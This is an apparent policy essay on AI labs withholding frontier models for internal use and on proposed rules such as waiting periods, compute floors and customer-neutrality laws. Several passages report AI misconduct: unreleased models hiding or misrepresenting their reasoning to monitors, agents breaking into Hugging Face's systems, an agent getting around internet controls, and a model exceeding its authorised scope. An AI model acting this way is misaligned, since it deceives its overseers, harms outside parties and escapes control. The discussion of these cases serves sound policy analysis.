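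thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out general skills that Model 2 didn't need for its internal purpose. If so, it would have made a poor product, and Anthropic would have had to do more work before selling it. This is the kind of work that Patel expects labs to skip as their research speeds up. thezvi also thinks Model 2 might have been too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might have worried about accelerating others. He considers all of these plausible good reasons, but the last one is also a reason for ladder-pulling.

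The delay to a rival was probably small. If Fable 5 gave a rival an uplift of 1.5 and Model 2 would have given it 1.55, going without Model 2 from mid-July to early December would have delayed the rival's research by about a week. The delay could be longer if the test of researchers' work is a better guide than the index, or if Fable 5's limits on model-building work slowed the rival's work.

### Astra before its release

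OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote on X that the model had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

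No one else at a frontier lab seems to have said so plainly that exclusive use of a model gave their lab an advantage over competitors. But Sottiaux was also promoting a product that had just gone on sale, and a model that saves OpenAI six months might do the same for a customer. He was talking about things OpenAI planned to ship, so he may have meant products like Codex rather than the research behind the next model. The six months were also partly a forecast, because DevDay was still to come and competitors could start using Astra before then.

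In July, Altman rejected hoarding and said he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands, which is compatible with what Sottiaux wrote. Any lab has a new model to itself during the weeks of testing, and its staff can benefit from that even if the lab releases the model as soon as it can. The two statements would conflict only if OpenAI had delayed Astra to keep the advantage for longer.

Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had also restricted its own work on Astra, and the chips allocated to that work fell by more than half. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to make the most of its head start, since a company with that aim would have had no reason to restrict its own work.

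Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether its researchers kept using the model. This matters because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a danger to the company that runs it. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so customers got a newer version at most about two months after the planned October release.

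### The models that staff were afraid to release

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to permanently reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely.

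According to these sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

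The sources are anonymous, and people who want their employer to slow down may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, employees who understood the implications of releasing these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. If the labs could earn more by keeping their best models to themselves, an executive who cared only about profit wouldn't release them, and these employees would have less to fear. People inside the companies apparently still think that selling the models earns more than keeping them, as the cost estimates for late 2026 also suggest.

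### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the extra six weeks would let Anthropic protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he calls the delay "very substantial"; six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

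Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 security problems and that smaller research projects would continue. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the "costly delays" that Amodei describes affected internal as well as commercial launches.

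Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pretraining delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. If so, its chips would have mostly stayed in use and the delay would have changed little. Another commenter thought that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would probably bring out a whistleblower. There isn't enough public information to decide between these views, though transferring more than 100 people would be a lot to do for a fake pause.

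The stock market's reaction is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan, which might mean that investors expected the pause to cost very little. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought shares because they thought the company's technology was further ahead than they had known.

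Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had also kept updating Mythos and Fable during the autumn. The pause gave competitors time to win customers, but it probably didn't slow research at companies that had new models of their own.

### Three explanations for holding a model back

A lab might withhold a model because the model is dangerous, because the lab has too few chips to serve it, or because the lab wants an advantage over rivals. The lab would behave differently in each case.

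If a lab is worried about misuse, it should give the model first to people who can use it for defence, even if they work for competitors, and release it once there are good filters. If it's worried about what the model might do on its own, it should restrict its own staff's access too. A lab short of chips should sell access to whoever pays most, and open the model to everyone when more chips arrive. A lab that wants to get ahead of its rivals should deny them access to the model, let its own researchers use it freely, and start training the next one as soon as possible.

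| What happened | Safety | Shortage of chips | Advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff used Mythos Preview while the public waited | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon got it for security work | Fits | Doesn't explain the choice | Mostly against |
| Fable 5 came with new filters, soon after a large deal for chips | Fits | Fits | Mostly against |
| OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra | Fits | Doesn't explain it | Against |
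| Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | Fits | Possible | Against |
| Anthropic used Model 2 heavily and didn't plan to release it | Possible | Possible | Fits |

All three explanations for a delayed release predict that the lab will use the model internally in the meantime. A lab that fears hackers can still trust its own engineers, and a lab without enough chips for millions of customers may have enough for a few thousand employees. Internal use is useful evidence only when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because a lab that was serious about safety would then slow its internal use too. Anthropic did so for only 24 hours with Mythos Preview, though its main concern about that model was misuse by others.

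Google's inclusion among the partners is good evidence that Anthropic didn't restrict the model mainly to keep it from rivals. Google trains frontier models itself, which makes it a more direct competitor than Microsoft or Amazon. The evidence is weaker because the partners' use was restricted to cybersecurity, so Anthropic could help secure Google's software without helping it build Gemini. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to include Google and Amazon, which sell Claude through their clouds. Even so, a company determined to keep its best model from rivals would probably not have let Google's engineers see what it could do.

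The timing of Fable 5's release fits both a shortage of chips and a wait for new filters. The model came out the month after Anthropic agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, and the new filters arrived with it.

Anthropic's choice of partners and terms for Mythos Preview suggests that it wasn't only rationing chips. If it had been, it would have sold access to the highest bidders and let them use the model for any legal purpose. Instead, it gave away $100 million of usage and limited it to security work. At the $6.84 of revenue that Anthropic earned per dollar of serving compute in early 2026, the donated usage would have taken only about $15 million of compute. A chip shortage may therefore have helped to keep the model from the general public, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the partners or why it restricted their use.

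A compute shortage is a weaker explanation for the November pause. Anthropic's compute bill had grown faster than its revenue in the third quarter, so the shortage had probably eased. Delaying a pretraining run frees chips for customers, but Anthropic was also holding back the new models that customers would have paid most for.

The labs also slowed their own work, which is the best evidence against rivalry as their motive for withholding models. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet controls, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and began making its own researchers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model. Each of these steps gives rivals time to catch up. We have only the labs' word for most of them, but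 a lab trying to protect its advantage would have kept working and said less.

Safety explains the withholding of Model 2 less well than it explains the other cases. Anthropic told Axios that it had never intended to release the model, and didn't say that it was too dangerous to release or too expensive to serve. Anthropic may have thought that turning Model 2 into a product wasn't worth the effort. That would still leave its rivals without the model, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic wanted to slow them down.

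Later releases could help tell these motives apart. If Anthropic kept Model 2 internal only because it lacked polish, a finished product should soon have had the same research abilities. Anthropic could show this by publishing the scores of Opus 5.5 and later models on the test where Model 2 reached 62.8%. If the released models stayed well below that score while the internal ones kept improving, it would seem more likely that Anthropic was deliberately keeping those abilities from its rivals.

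## Proposed rules on internal use and access

A law could limit when a lab's researchers may use a new model, how many chips they get, or which customers the lab can turn away. It wouldn't have to establish why a lab kept a model like Model 2 to itself. The people who proposed such rules in 2026 mostly wanted to slow AI development. Only the proposal about customers was a response to labs cutting off companies that depended on their models. None of these rules is in force, apart from a short wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself.

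### A waiting period for new models

In his November essay, Amodei listed five principles for a law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit that would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier and starts when training ends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

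The wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If Anthropic has cleared the model as safe for internal use, staff can use it for safety and security research in the meantime.

The rule would shorten the time in which only the lab's own research benefits from a new model, though it wouldn't oblige the lab to release anything. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before Fable 5 came out. If a 90-day wait had begun at the start of that period, they could have used the model to improve its successors for only the last 15 days. With the invented uplifts of 1.5 and 1.2 used earlier, Anthropic would have gained about 0.15 months on a rival instead of 1.0. With a 14-day wait, it would have gained 0.9 months. This assumes that Anthropic's older models were no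 better than the rival's, and that it wouldn't have postponed the release to make up for the wait.

The research share of compute would probably stay about the same. When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that this weakens the rule because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they aren't independent support because both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model.

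Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he is nearly speechless at how short 14 days is. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that loss by 84 days. By the same calculation, six 60-day waits would delay it by 360 days, almost three times Gould and Bostock's figure. Häggström's figure is higher because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which he calls optimistic.

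Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, and he cites Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin as allies in a debate about whether labs should stop on their own. Competition would explain Amodei's reluctance. If a new model gives an uplift of 1.5 and the old one 1.2, a lab that waited 90 days alone would fall 0.9 months behind an equal rival with every new model. But this explanation doesn't address Häggström's objection, because he considers the race itself the danger.

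Lifland is more favourable, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for longer waits. In his model, the wait has a much larger effect than Anthropic's delayed training run, which he estimates will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But he wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and he doubts that a slowdown in America alone can make the risk very small.

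Someone would have to check what the new model does during the wait. Amodei wants the law to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that this is practical. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic hasn't said that anyone checks what happens during its 14-day period, or that it will publish a log of the jobs that used the model.

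A lab could evade the rule most easily by calling its work safety research, because such research can also improve capabilities. For example, training a coding agent to admit that its tests failed makes it more honest and probably a better programmer. A lab could also improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities", or use an unfinished version before training ends and the rule's clock starts. Lifland's longer delays depend on the assumption, which he calls generous, that the rule covers every incremental improvement from January 2027.

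### Patel's amendment: release the model first

Patel would add a condition to Amodei's proposal. No lab could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He hopes this would help labs find alignment problems, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and prevent one company from accumulating too much power.

Under this rule, customers would have a model three months before the lab's researchers could use it for AI research, so the release gap for that work would become negative. Anthropic couldn't have used Mythos Preview to improve later models until about September 7, 2026, 90 days after Fable 5 came out, although its staff had the model in February. It couldn't have used Model 2 for this purpose without releasing it. The amendment doesn't limit the research share, so the lab could give its older models just as many chips.

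One objection is that releasing a model spreads its dangerous abilities. Some employees fear releasing their companies' newest models because they think determined users will get past any safeguard. Patel replies that if a lab can't trust its monitoring, it has even more reason to keep the model away from AI research. If the monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, they won't catch many agents poisoning the next model's training data.

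This reply works well for models that might act against their makers, but less well for misuse. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders could have used it for hacking. A model that faithfully follows instructions can be dangerous when criminals use it and fairly safe when a lab's engineers do. Patel says the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. I think that is only partly true, because a public release also requires protection against misuse by millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying.

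Patel would let labs take time after training a model to build safeguards before they release it. But a lab in a hurry to use its new model for research would then have a strong reason to cut that time short.

Outsiders could easily check when the 90 days began, because a release is public, but they would still need inspectors to find out what the lab's researchers were using. A lab could release a model in name only, at a very high price or with tiny usage limits, and wait for the 90 days to pass. It could also release one version and keep a stronger version of the same underlying model for itself. A workable rule would have to specify how many people must have access and how far the internal version may differ from the public one.

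Patel says one such difference might be sensible, which is for released models to refuse frontier AI research so that foreign adversaries can't use them for it while American labs wait. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5. After 90 days, the lab could use its full model for research while its rivals' engineers still got refusals. The amendment would therefore make the model's existence public without ending ladder-pulling.

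### Reserving most chips for customers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting the research share directly. The government would require frontier labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including experiments, training runs and the agents that help with them. The labs' recent research shares are far higher.

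| | Outside customers | All research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 51% | about 49% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% |
| Under the proposed floors | at least 70% | at most 30%, of which 25% is published safety research |

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Under the proposed floors, it would have had to spend at least $6.27 billion of that on serving customers, more than twice what it did spend on them. Only about $450 million would have remained for capabilities research. The additional chips used to serve customers would probably have earned less than the existing ones.

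If research compute were cut from 66% of the total to 5%, about a thirteenth of it would remain, and by Greenblatt's rule of thumb the same researchers would work at 31% of their old speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, which would raise the speed to 43%. Both figures are too low, because part of the 66% is already safety research or ordinary office use.

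The floors would encourage, but not force, a lab to release its newest model, because a lab with that many chips reserved for customers needs something they want to buy.

#### Who decides what counts as safety research?

Auditors could compare a lab's records with what its chips were doing, but they would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring labs to publish the code and results from the reserved 25% of compute, with a few exceptions such as details of a model's architecture. A lab that secretly used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but have to share the improvements with its competitors, so it would have less reason to do it.

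Publication could also make the safety research worse, because a lab might avoid running experiments on its best models and production code if it had to reveal how they work. The AI Futures Project recognises this problem and would start with a floor of about 5%, let researchers ask auditors for exceptions, and raise it if the arrangement worked. It also considers an alternative in which the research stays private and auditors judge whether it is really about safety.

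Floors could also slow safety work because much of the time they gain would come early, when models are less useful as safety researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time would be most valuable later. Still, 25% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.2 billion. No published accounts give current spending on safety compute, so we can't tell whether that would be a large increase.

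#### Moving research outside the lab

A lab could get around the customer floor by using the compute it sells to customers for its own research. It might sell chip time to a friendly company, which would use the lab's model to generate training data and sell the data back. Or it could train its next model on records of what customers did with the current one. The AI Futures Project would forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors and whistleblowers would help enforce the ban.

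A lab could meet the floor more simply by changing how it counts compute. For example, including the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models could cut OpenAI's 2025 research share by about ten percentage points. A law would have to specify whose chips count and whether a lab should measure its share in dollars or chip-hours. Labs could also generate a large stock of training data before the rule took effect.

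A percentage floor also favours companies that already have many customers. Z.ai spent only about $9 million on serving customers in the first half of 2025. Under the 70% rule, a similar company that couldn't find more customers could use less than $13 million of compute in total, compared with Z.ai's $192 million. A rule intended to slow the leaders could therefore stop a newcomer almost completely. Tech Trenches makes a related complaint that, under Amodei's proposals, a lab trying to reach the frontier would pay the same compliance costs as Anthropic with far less money.

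### Using only models that are nine months old

The AI Futures Project also proposes an alternative to the customer floor. Labs could keep their chips, but for AI research they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers in early December 2026 could have used Opus 4.6 and perhaps the earliest version of Mythos Preview, but nothing newer.

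A lab that released its models within nine months would have no exclusive use of them in research, so the release gap would become negative here too. However, the rule would not require a release, and the research share could stay where it is. Compared with the floors, the rule would allow faster progress while models are weak and slow it more once they are strong. It would have the most effect if AI research were accelerating quickly, because models nine months apart would then differ greatly in ability. People who doubt that such an acceleration is coming should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden.

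Auditors would have to read what agents were doing and decide whether it was AI research. This could be hard to judge, because a programmer who asks a new model to speed up the customer service software may also speed up the lab's later experiments. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would create the same loophole as in Amodei's proposal. The AI Futures Project would remove these exceptions if labs abused them.

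Chinese labs wouldn't have to follow either rule, which is a serious problem for the one limiting American researchers to nine-month-old models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, so American researchers could be working with weaker models than Chinese researchers, who could use their newest models immediately.

The customer floor has a similar problem. The top American labs have 16 units of compute for every unit that Chinese labs have. If the American labs could use only 5% of theirs for capabilities, they would have 0.8 units for that work. Chinese labs with research shares like MiniMax's or Z.ai's would use 0.79 to 0.95 units for research, so the American advantage in research compute would disappear.

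That comparison leaves out how much the Chinese labs depend on following American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that without American models and methods to learn from, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, and says the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. This objection applies more strongly to Patel's amendment, which would give foreign labs a new model to copy three months before its maker could use it for research.

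Nobody has agreed on how large a lead would make a slowdown safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs must improve their models more slowly, but he also thinks America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that if the answer is always "further", the need to get ahead first will block any limit on speed.

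### Equal treatment for customers

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) focuses on software companies that build products on other companies' models. It proposes forbidding labs from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, and from cutting off customers for competing with them. It compares this to the rules that made railroads and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms.

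The Vanderbilt paper *AI Neutrality*, which Ramzanali wrote with Akhil Rajan, includes a draft statute that would ban unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers, including in which versions of a model they can use. Labs couldn't favour their own subsidiaries or companies they had invested in, and they would have to publish their prices and policies on refusing service. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

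It's much less clear that the rule would help a rival lab. Anthropic could argue that OpenAI isn't in the same situation as a maker of legal software, because OpenAI might copy Claude. The limits on Fable 5 also applied to every customer on the same terms, though mainly frontier developers would have noticed them. If a lab doesn't sell a model to anyone, it has no customers to discriminate between.

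The paper's general principle goes further than its draft statute. In the introduction, Ramzanali and Rajan say that equal treatment should include a provider's own uses of its model. Taken literally, that could require Anthropic to offer customers any model its researchers use, which would close the release gap. But the statute refers to customers, and a lab's research department probably isn't one. For the same reason, the statute's ban on giving affiliated companies priority for scarce chips probably wouldn't limit the share of compute that goes to research.

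A customer that was cut off would notice at once and could complain, and regulators could check published prices and policies. Regulators would have more trouble proving that a lab had quietly made its model's answers worse. A lab could also avoid the rule by withholding a model from everyone, or by setting terms that only its rivals would break.

Dangerous models are a smaller problem for this proposal because it lets labs deny access to foreign adversaries and act against illegal activity and security incidents. It's unclear whether these exceptions would cover an arrangement like Project Glasswing, which left out organisations that might have had equally good uses for Mythos Preview.

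Ramzanali and Rajan consider an act of Congress the most direct route, though the Federal Trade Commission or the courts could also impose such a rule. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar favouritism by large platforms, but according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI. The president could veto any American bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives.

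### Equal access can speed up AI development

A rule against ladder-pulling gives more researchers the best tools, while a rule to slow AI development keeps those tools out of research for longer. Suppose the leading lab has a new model that gives an uplift of 1.5, and both it and one rival already have models that give 1.2. The table shows how much research each lab would do in three months, measured in months of work without AI.

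| Rule for the new model | Leader | Rival | Effect on the lead | Both labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the leader withholds it | 4.5 | 3.6 | Leader gains 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Both labs can use it from the first day | 4.5 | 4.5 | None | 9.0 |
| Neither lab can use it for research | 3.6 | 3.6 | None | 7.2 |
| Only the leader has to wait | 3.6 | 4.5 | Rival gains 0.9 | 8.1 |

Equal access and a wait for everyone both keep the leader from pulling ahead. The two labs do the most research under equal access and the least when everyone has to wait. The last row shows what Patel's amendment would produce if the released model helped with AI research and rivals could use it immediately.

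Equal access could also make it harder for a careful lab to slow down, because its rivals would be closer behind. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that any intervention should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious labs. A neutrality rule could disadvantage them by requiring a lab with strong safeguards to sell its best coding model to one with weak safeguards. But if labs could decide which rivals are careful enough, every lab could use safety as an excuse for refusing to sell.

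A single date for everyone would reduce the conflict. Neither a model's maker nor its customers could use it for frontier AI research until 90 days after its release. This would slow research without giving the maker an advantage, at least among labs that obeyed. But the maker would need to recognise and block customers' requests that involve such research. As with Fable 5, that would probably block some innocent users too.
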